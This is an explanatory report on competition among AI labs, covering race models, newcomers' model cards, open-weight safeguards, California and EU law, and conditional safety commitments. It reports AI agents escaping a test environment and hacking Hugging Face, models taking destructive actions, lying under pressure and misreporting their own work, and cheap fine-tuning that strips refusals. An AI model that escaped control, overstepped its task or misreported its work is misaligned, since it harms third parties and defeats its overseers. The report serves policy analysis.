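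The race model contains a version of this argument. When all abilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second-best team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams usually shrinks that lead. The average gap between the top two falls from m/3 with two teams to m/6 with five.

The time a leader can spare depends on its lead over its nearest rival, so a tenth developer two years behind would not reduce that time. Chinese models are about seven months behind on average, so Anthropic and OpenAI probably give each other more reason to hurry than Chinese developers give either of them.

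A lead gives a lab time for extra safety work, but the lab could instead use that time to sell its model without competition or to build a stronger one. The lab can also use each month of its lead only once. If it has a six-month lead and uses four months for safety work on one model, it starts work on the next only two months ahead.

A large lead may even be dangerous if the follower is desperate. The lead gives the leader time to be careful, but that time is worth much less if the follower uses it to release something reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that can use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. If the countries are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it uses a risky version while it is behind, and the risk to both countries falls once it catches up. If they are less hostile or the follower is weak,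 it uses a risky version only if it catches up.

A behavioral experiment suggests something similar. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behavior contributed to unsafe choices, as did participants' attitudes to risk. The experiment is only suggestive, because companies have boards and lawyers, and far more money at stake.

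### Luck, time and the chance to respond

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two countries. They vary how decisive a lead is:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead))

A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 2, and a 99% chance when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

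Luck also reverses part of the original result on information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of abilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Countries that know they are far apart compete less, and close rivals have less reason to cut corners when luck plays a large part. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four.

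The same paper considers a race in which safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, as it does when several labs release powerful models. The risk is higher in this race because each side controls only part of the overall safety, so its own precautions do less to protect what it would win.

The length of the race matters as well. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race of many rounds, with a small income in each round and a large prize at the end. Careless labs work v times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability p. If the prize is close, two careless labs reach it v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. They would both do better to be careful if v(1 − p) is less than 1, or:

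p > 1 − 1/v

But a careless lab takes the whole prize from a careful rival, so careful behavior spreads only if the risk is higher:

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If careless labs are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between the two limits, all the labs would gain if everyone were careful, but competition makes them careless. Below 33%, labs do better on average by taking the risk, and a rule that forced them to be careful would lower welfare. When the prize is far away, income along the way matters more, and careful labs do better unless accidents and detection are both unlikely. In some of these long races, labs are more careful than would be best for them.

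Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. Their finding that rules can do harm therefore has little bearing on accidents that mainly hurt outsiders.

Real labs can also watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins when the best AI gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high they hold back without any agreement, because a disaster would end the profits of both. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. A leader that holds back may pull ahead and then pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, much as the lead-time argument supposes.

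Secrecy makes this restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race became more dangerous when teams knew more about each other's capabilities, but their teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to one another. Labs release new models every few months and can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer analysis is the better guide. The leading labs also keep some of their strongest models internal, which is the kind of secrecy that worries Fudenberg and Koh.

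### Recent models of a growing number of labs

Two papers from 2026 directly study what happens when more labs enter the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race toward artificial general intelligence. In the model, when there are more firms, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

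Once more than a certain number of firms are competing, they keep racing even though they expect to lose from it on average. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

The effect of extra resources also changes at this number. Below it, extra resources reduce the risk because firms can put more into safety, but above it they increase the risk. Limiting chips could therefore increase the risk if only a few labs are competing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives a different condition for evenly matched labs. More expensive compute improves safety only if additional compute raises performance faster than it raises safety.

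*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the race between labs, covering the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable, while the share it spends on safety stays at 5%.

| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
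|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with a common limit on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The direction of these results is more informative than the percentages, which are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% risk for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the value of a head start so that three labs spend half their compute on research. If the risk starts at 25% instead, a common limit lowers it to about 4%.

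The table's increase from two labs to five also depends on the assumption that, at any given speed, the total danger stays the same when labs join, so each lab accounts for less of it. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the labs may spend less on capability research as their number grows beyond three. In the cases Gan calculates, the total risk still rises, so a newcomer can increase it even if every existing lab becomes a little more careful, because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

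### How well the assumptions fit AI labs

#### Safety work and speed

Some safety work slows a lab down. Chips that run safety experiments can't train a stronger model at the same time. A lab that finds a dangerous ability just before a launch has to delay the model or release it without a tested safeguard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between countries would draw money and time away from safety research and make it harder for those countries to cooperate on it.

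Some safety work also improves the product. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The training also made the model more truthful. Competition gives labs more reason to do this kind of work than to do work that customers never notice, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

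Labs may also respond to better safety methods by moving faster. In Gan's model, more productive safety research reduces the risk, but the labs then race harder, which undoes 26% to 34% of the gain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a similar effect, in which countries are tempted to use riskier versions of a technology when it becomes safer.

#### The prize for being first

In the original model, the winner takes everything, which poorly describes a market that three leading labs share. Gan's main case is milder because a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only 2.5. If a head start is half as decisive, the share of compute used for research falls from 50% to 8% and the risk falls from 75% to 49%.

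But being first may become more valuable. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several ways an early lead could last. Users produce data that improves the model, and AI agents that know a customer's habits are hard to replace. AI-run research could also let the leading lab keep pulling ahead.

An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expects competitive pressure to be stronger in AI than it was in the car and chemical industries, on the assumption that the winner takes all. That assumption fits a race to automate research better than it fits the current market for chatbots and coding agents.

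#### Who pays for an accident

In the original model, every team loses everything in a disaster, whoever caused it. That assumption is reasonable if the disaster is losing control of a very powerful AI. It doesn't fit a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, because customers and courts will mostly blame the company that made it. A lab has more reason to avoid mistakes when it alone suffers the consequences.

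On the other hand, labs rarely pay the full cost of the harm they cause. Most victims of a large cyberattack or an epidemic would be outsiders, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. The original model leaves out harm to outsiders, so its teams may be more careful than real labs would be.

Choi and colleagues calculate what share of the harm a single firm must pay for to release its AI at the right time for society. The harm others bear, divided by the harm the firm pays for, should equal the benefit to customers divided by the firm's profit. If customers gain three times as much as the firm earns, for example, the firm should pay for a quarter of the total harm. If it pays for less, it has too strong an incentive to release early. With two firms, competition can lead to early release even when the liability is right.

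#### Promises

If labs could make binding promises, they could all agree to be careful, and even one lab's promise would help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety. But in Gan's results, if one of three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common limit, the others reduce theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the common limit would achieve. With a smaller prize, rivals might respond to a modest cut by speeding up.

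An agreement can hold without a court to enforce it. In *The IAEA Solution*, the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the agreement because it would lose something by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back for a similar reason, provided the danger is great enough and each can see what the other is doing.

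Companies also risk violating antitrust law if they agree with competitors to limit research. An agreement about safety measures is easier to defend but may not slow the race. Gan does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, to slow it, because the accord places no limit on speed.

Another participant in the expert survey suggests that developers set up an insurance company that they own together. It could set minimum standards and check that its owners follow them. A lab that broke the standards might lose its insurance, so its promise to follow them would be more credible than one made only in a press release. But a lab could still leave if it expected to gain enough from being first.

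### The case that competition improves safety

A customer can punish a careless lab by buying from another one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies companies that build competing products on the same AI model, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses money and reputation. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others. Competing companies therefore generally invest more in safety than the amount that would maximize their combined profit.

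The company that supplies the AI model may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. Tsoy's main model also has only one supplier, so it shows how competition affects a lab's customers but not how it affects rival labs. Customers with a choice of suppliers could push labs in the same direction, but only over problems they can observe. An agency notices when its chatbot gives bad advice, but it can't tell whether a lab has its strongest internal model under control. Tsoy's analysis also excludes catastrophic risks.

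Competition can also make firms wait. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms decide whether to release an AI now or test it further. Each would like the other to go first, because a rival's release reveals whether the technology is safe. If the firms' own tests are imprecise and their technologies are similar, they may release later than would maximize their joint profit. They rush to release when their own tests are precise or the advantage of going first is large.

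This caution depends on the model's assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. A firm can do that with a chatbot on its own servers, but it can't recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded or undo a catastrophe. Similar technology also makes a race to release more likely overall, and labs that copy each other's methods or distill each other's models may share flaws.

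Insurers can reward safety by charging careful companies less. In the nineteenth century, Hartford Steam Boiler inspected the boilers it insured, which gave factory owners a financial reason to maintain them. Boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn which ones were dangerous. Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them. Insurance is therefore more promising for frequent, limited harms, such as data leaks and faulty advice.

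Investors have an interest in safety too, since a valuable company has a lot to lose. In Gan's model, each lab has some value that it keeps whoever wins, as long as no catastrophe happens. When the prize for winning is three times that value, the labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize equals that value instead, they spend 8%, and the risk falls to 49%. But investors who expect very large profits from being first may press the company to hurry.

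A careful lab can also change what others do. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". If one lab shows that a safeguard is practical, customers and regulators may expect it from everyone. In Han and colleagues' model, some labs start out careful and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. These labs do well in long races, where good behavior has time to spread, and badly when the prize is close.

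A new competitor could be more careful than the existing labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public AI project that put safety first could make its private competitors more cautious. Jensen and colleagues find, however, that subsidizing a lab that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals typically makes the race safer, while subsidizing one that is only somewhat more concerned often makes the race more dangerous. A challenger with slightly better safety practices than the leading labs may therefore do more harm than good by joining the race.

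Finally, being first is worth less when rivals copy quickly. In Gan's model, if every lab published all its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the labs would slow down as much as they would under a common limit. Real imitation is slower and less complete, and foreign rivals outside any agreement can also use published findings.

Imitation also shortens the leader's lead, which leaves less time for extra safety work. If followers needed only days to copy a new model, being first would be worth little, so the leader would lose almost nothing by waiting. If they needed years, the leader could delay a release for a long time and still be first. Most challengers are now several months behind, which is long enough for a lab to earn billions from being first but gives it only those months for extra safety work.

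## What newcomers publish about safety and what the law requires of them

Customers and governments can respond to a lab's safety practices only if they can see them, and much of what they see is in the lab's model cards. A challenger's disclosures can change as it grows. SpaceXAI, for example, released a model with no safety report in July 2025 and published a 28-page model card a year later. By then, California and the European Union required some disclosure by law.

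### Grok's record

xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, released Grok 4 in July 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to be open about its models' abilities and risk assessments. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Marks works for a competitor, but users soon found behavior that a report might have warned them about. When people asked about politics, for example, Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering.

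Nolan notes that leading labs Google and OpenAI had also released some models before publishing the cards that described them. xAI published a card for Grok 4 on August 20, about six weeks after the launch, and the card for Grok 4.1 that November had the same date as the model's release.

The model card was late again with Grok 4.5. Cursor's users got the model on July 8, 2026, and SpaceXAI's card is dated July 14. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported that the model had no card. The article appears to be AI-generated, but the card's date supports this claim.

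SpaceXAI revised the card on July 20 to correct a misleading comparison on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce known software flaws and build working attacks on them. The first version listed Grok 4.5 at 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.0%. Grok was tested without its usual safeguards, while Opus scored zero because it refused the tasks. The revised card uses Anthropic's own result for Opus without safeguards, which is 78.1%.

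The revision also introduced the mistaken scores for DeepSearchQA, the test of web research. Grok scored 85.3% in the first version, just ahead of Opus.

### What the Grok 4.5 card reports

SpaceXAI writes that the card is mainly meant to describe the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. About 14 pages cover coding, engineering, office work and research, and eight cover dangerous abilities, refusals and behavior. The table gives the main results from those eight pages, plus one honesty test that the card lists under coding.

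| Area | What the test measures | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Attacks on known software flaws, without safeguards | 80.4% succeeded |
| | Harmful or borderline hacking requests, with safeguards | Complied with 7.8% |
| Biology and chemistry | Solving problems in virology experiments | 65.5% correct |
| | Hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry | 90.9% and 87.3% correct |
| | Dangerous biology and chemistry requests, with safeguards | Refused 97.9% and 96.7% |
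| Other refusals | Harmful requests in six languages | Complied with 1.1% |
| | Requests that use tricks to get around refusals | Complied with 0.73% |
| Honesty | Reports on its own coding work | 84% fully true |
| | Pressure to lie | Lied in 0.67% of cases |

Grok 4.5 came within four points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the CyberGym benchmark. Anyone could buy access to Grok 4.5, unlike Mythos 5, so its refusals matter more. It complied with about one in 13 of the hacking requests that SpaceXAI says it should refuse. Some of these were borderline requests that a security researcher might have good reason to make.

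The biology results are harder to judge. SpaceXAI says Grok's knowledge is below its threshold for concern but doesn't give the threshold in the card. When researchers introduced the virology test in 2025, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialties. Grok scored 65.5%, about three times as high. A high score on written questions doesn't prove that a model could help someone complete a dangerous experiment, but it does give SpaceXAI a reason to explain why the result is acceptable.

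The two versions of the card also differ on how SpaceXAI ran one of these tests. According to the first, it measured hazardous knowledge with safeguards on, and according to the second, it measured biology and chemistry without them. The scores are identical. The difference matters because a test understates a model's knowledge when the model refuses some questions.

A determined user may still be able to trick a model that has a low failure rate. If each attempt had an independent 0.73% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that fails once will often fail again, but automated attackers can make far more than 100 attempts.

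Grok's reported rate of lying has fallen sharply, but some of the drop may come from a change in grading. In its 2025 model cards, xAI reported that Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs, and that Grok 4.1 lied in 49% when it reasoned before answering. The figure for Grok 4.5 is below 1%, but SpaceXAI no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. The Grok 4.5 card doesn't give the older models' scores under the new rules, so nobody can tell how much of the drop is real.

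Grok also reported its own work more accurately than its rivals did. In SpaceXAI's internal test, 84% of Grok's reports were fully true, compared with 59% of Opus 4.8's. About one in six of Grok's reports still included something false, which is a practical problem for a company that lets an agent work unsupervised.

### Why SpaceXAI limits its safeguards, and what the card leaves out

SpaceXAI describes its safeguards as "high-precision and non-intrusive". It says it doesn't restrict any legitimate use and never secretly switches a user to a weaker model. It wants people to be able to use Grok for science, AI research and the protection of critical infrastructure.

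This concern is reasonable, because refusals can hurt defenders as well as attackers, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. But the card gives little evidence that Grok balances these risks better. SpaceXAI says it used harmless requests to check for needless refusals, but it reports refusal rates only for harmless requests about hacking.

The card names no outside organization that tested the model's safety. It also reports no tests of whether Grok would evade monitoring, resist correction or take harmful actions that nobody asked for. According to Park, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, from the same summer, describes cases where the model took destructive actions or went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic has said outside evaluators tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

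OpenAI and Anthropic treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible danger, because a model that speeds up its own development could become hard to control. SpaceXAI tested Grok on 29 tasks from its engineers' work, such as debugging training systems and checking training data, but presents the results as a benefit to users. The company may have done more safety testing than the card reports, though customers have no way to know.

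### Safeguards on downloadable models

Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi published the weights of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, respectively. Safety results for a model with published weights apply only to the version the developer released, because anyone who downloads the weights can change them.

A model learns to refuse through training, and its refusals depend on the same weights as its other abilities. Someone who has the weights can train the model further and weaken the refusals while keeping most of the abilities. Evaluators spent about $4,400 to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals. A closed lab can watch for misuse and suspend a customer's account, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it on their own computers.

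Some safeguards are not included when people download a model. In a paper on R1 published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's older GPT-4o. DeepSeek rated it higher with a separate system that checks requests and answers. A company that runs R1 on its own servers has to build such a system itself.

Outside tests have found weak refusals even in unmodified Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center also promotes American AI, so independent confirmation would be useful, but small choices in the test are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The result is more than a year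 old and covers only one Chinese developer.

Besides testing the version it plans to release, a developer can test what a hostile user might achieve by retraining it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI reported that the copy stayed below the level it classifies as high risk, but a later user may find better methods.

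Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 with models of about 7 billion parameters. This reduced the models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and the researchers could not easily restore it with further training. However, the models could still use the missing information if someone included it in a prompt. The method is harder to apply to hacking, because the skills for finding a flaw in a program are also useful for repairing it.

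### Do challengers rate worse?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies' safety practices. The table shows grades from two editions of its AI Safety Index. The scores use a scale like that of American universities, where an A is worth about 4.

| Company | Founded | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
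| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | 2023 | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Z.ai | 2019 | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |
| Meta | 2004 | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba | 1999 | – | D− (0.98) |

The three leading labs scored higher than every challenger in both editions. But no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people, and Nolan writes that the July edition found no company adequately prepared for the risks of advanced AI.

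Age and size explain little of the difference in scores. Anthropic has the best score and is younger than five of the other seven companies. Meta and Alibaba are among the oldest and richest, yet they scored about the same as DeepSeek. Company policy is a better explanation. Much of what earns points on the index, such as a published safety framework or a procedure for whistleblowers, costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Z.ai and DeepSeek each gained at least half a point in five months, although changes in the grading may explain some of that gain.

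The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a lab that tests carefully but publishes nothing can score worse than one that publishes good policies and ignores them. Chinese companies may be at a further disadvantage because they answer to Chinese regulators, whose requirements differ from the practices an American nonprofit looks for.

### What California and the European Union require

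California's main law on frontier models, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have additional duties.

The EU's AI Act applies to developers regardless of revenue. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and summarize their training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer can dispute this, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also classify models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

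| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the strictest duties | None |
| Strictest duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

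SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose safety measures they choose themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a near-final version of the bill. Under that version, a large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a model, summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every few months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish only basic information, such as a model's intended uses.

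The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The remaining fines are small for the companies they cover. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX took in $1 million about every nine minutes. At that pace, the EU's limit of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.7 billion.

Policy researchers are still debating which companies such laws should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists this among the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53, which has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

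### How the laws apply to three kinds of newcomer

#### A rich company that buys its way in

SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates together, so SpaceX can't avoid the strictest duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Its training compute is probably also above the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SpaceXAI used tens of thousands of chips for Grok 4.5, and about 20,000 such chips running at 40% of their peak speed would pass the threshold in roughly two months.

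If the law covers Grok 4.5, its card came out too late, six days after the model. SpaceXAI could still have met the deadline by publishing the required information elsewhere. The card doesn't say whether outside evaluators took part in the risk assessment.

A well-funded company with little revenue has lighter duties. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has no products to sell. Without revenue, it would not count as a large developer no matter how much compute it used. It would also have no release to publish a report about, but it would still have to report serious incidents to the state.

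#### A small firm that trains an open-weight model further

Under SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it uses enough compute itself. Cursor's Composer 2.5 shows how much further training a company can do without reaching that level. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, the base model, on about 30 trillion tokens in total:

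6 × 32 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

That was about 15% of the compute for Composer 2.5, so the total was roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Cursor's own share was about a third of California's threshold.

The EU would probably treat Cursor as the developer of a new model. Under guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies an existing model counts as the developer of a new one if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Cursor used almost six times as much as the original training, and the total compute for Composer 2.5 is also above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

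Neither test covers a firm that only removes a model's safeguards. Removing them takes so little compute that the firm would stay far below both thresholds, even if the modified model were much more dangerous than the original. Other laws would still apply if someone used the model to commit a crime.

#### A foreign developer

Kimi K3 may also be below California's threshold. Moonshot has not said how many of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time, but if the share is about 3%, as in K2.5, the number is 86 billion. Training on the 20 trillion tokens that Moonshot has mentioned would then take about 10²⁵ operations, not counting reinforcement learning. By this rough estimate, K3 is right at the EU's threshold but at a tenth of California's. Moonshot could therefore have no duties under SB 53 for a model that ranked third in the world in July.

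The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk needs a representative in the EU. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but the order would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Collecting a fine from a company with no offices or property in Europe would also be difficult.

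Compute becomes a worse measure of danger as training gets more efficient, because training a model with the same abilities takes fewer operations each year. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53.

Congress could add federal rules, but none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Developers covered by SB 53 would therefore still have to comply with it wherever it is stricter than the federal rules.

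### Enforcement so far

The first public dispute over SB 53 involved a leading lab, OpenAI. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework by releasing the model without added safeguards against deception, sabotage and hidden abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

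OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such independence, so it relied on indirect tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

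The dispute reveals a weakness in SB 53. The law holds a company to its own framework, so a company that makes precise promises is easier to accuse of breaking them than one that makes vague promises. This gives a new developer a reason to keep its first framework vague.

In a more serious case in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The following month, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Stricter rules could make such accidents less likely but would be harder for a small competitor to afford.

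California opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. The California Department of Justice is also monitoring the rest of the industry, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued on November 16. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.

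The cover of the complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 defines serious incidents narrowly. Under the bill the Assembly committee described, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury. The older laws also allow broader remedies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

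OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

Challengers face legal pressure too. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a separate California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. The company argued that disclosure would destroy its trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Four days before the state sued OpenAI, advocacy groups filed their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but no Chinese developer. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of the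 five has a realistic plan to prevent harm from its models.

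## How competition changes the leading labs' safety commitments

California requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves, but they can rewrite those frameworks. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each made some of their precautions depend on what other developers do. Anthropic also gave up an unconditional promise to stop training if its safety work fell behind.

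### What the labs promised before and after

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and described how capable a model could become before it needed the next level. If Anthropic couldn't have those safeguards ready in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", and this promise applied whatever other companies did.

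Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans regardless of what its rivals do, but it writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own commitments when it comes to the most capable models. For example, Anthropic thinks that if AI could help a team of experts create new biological weapons, every developer should protect its model weights well enough to stop most attacks by the best state hackers. For its own models in that situation, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use.

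Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

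Anthropic replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
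| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

OpenAI had added a narrower provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism at the time. OpenAI says the framework is still the basis of its approach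 to severe risks.

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer uses them. It wrote that its own adoption of these safeguards might depend on what others did.

In its framework from the same month, Meta instead asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, meaning that people could not cause it with tools they already had. A rival's release can therefore lower the risk Meta assigns to its own model, if the rival's model already gives people the same ability. Other labs use similar reasoning, often called marginal risk analysis. Under Anthropic's policy, the board and the independent trust that helps oversee the company must approve decisions that rely heavily on such analysis.

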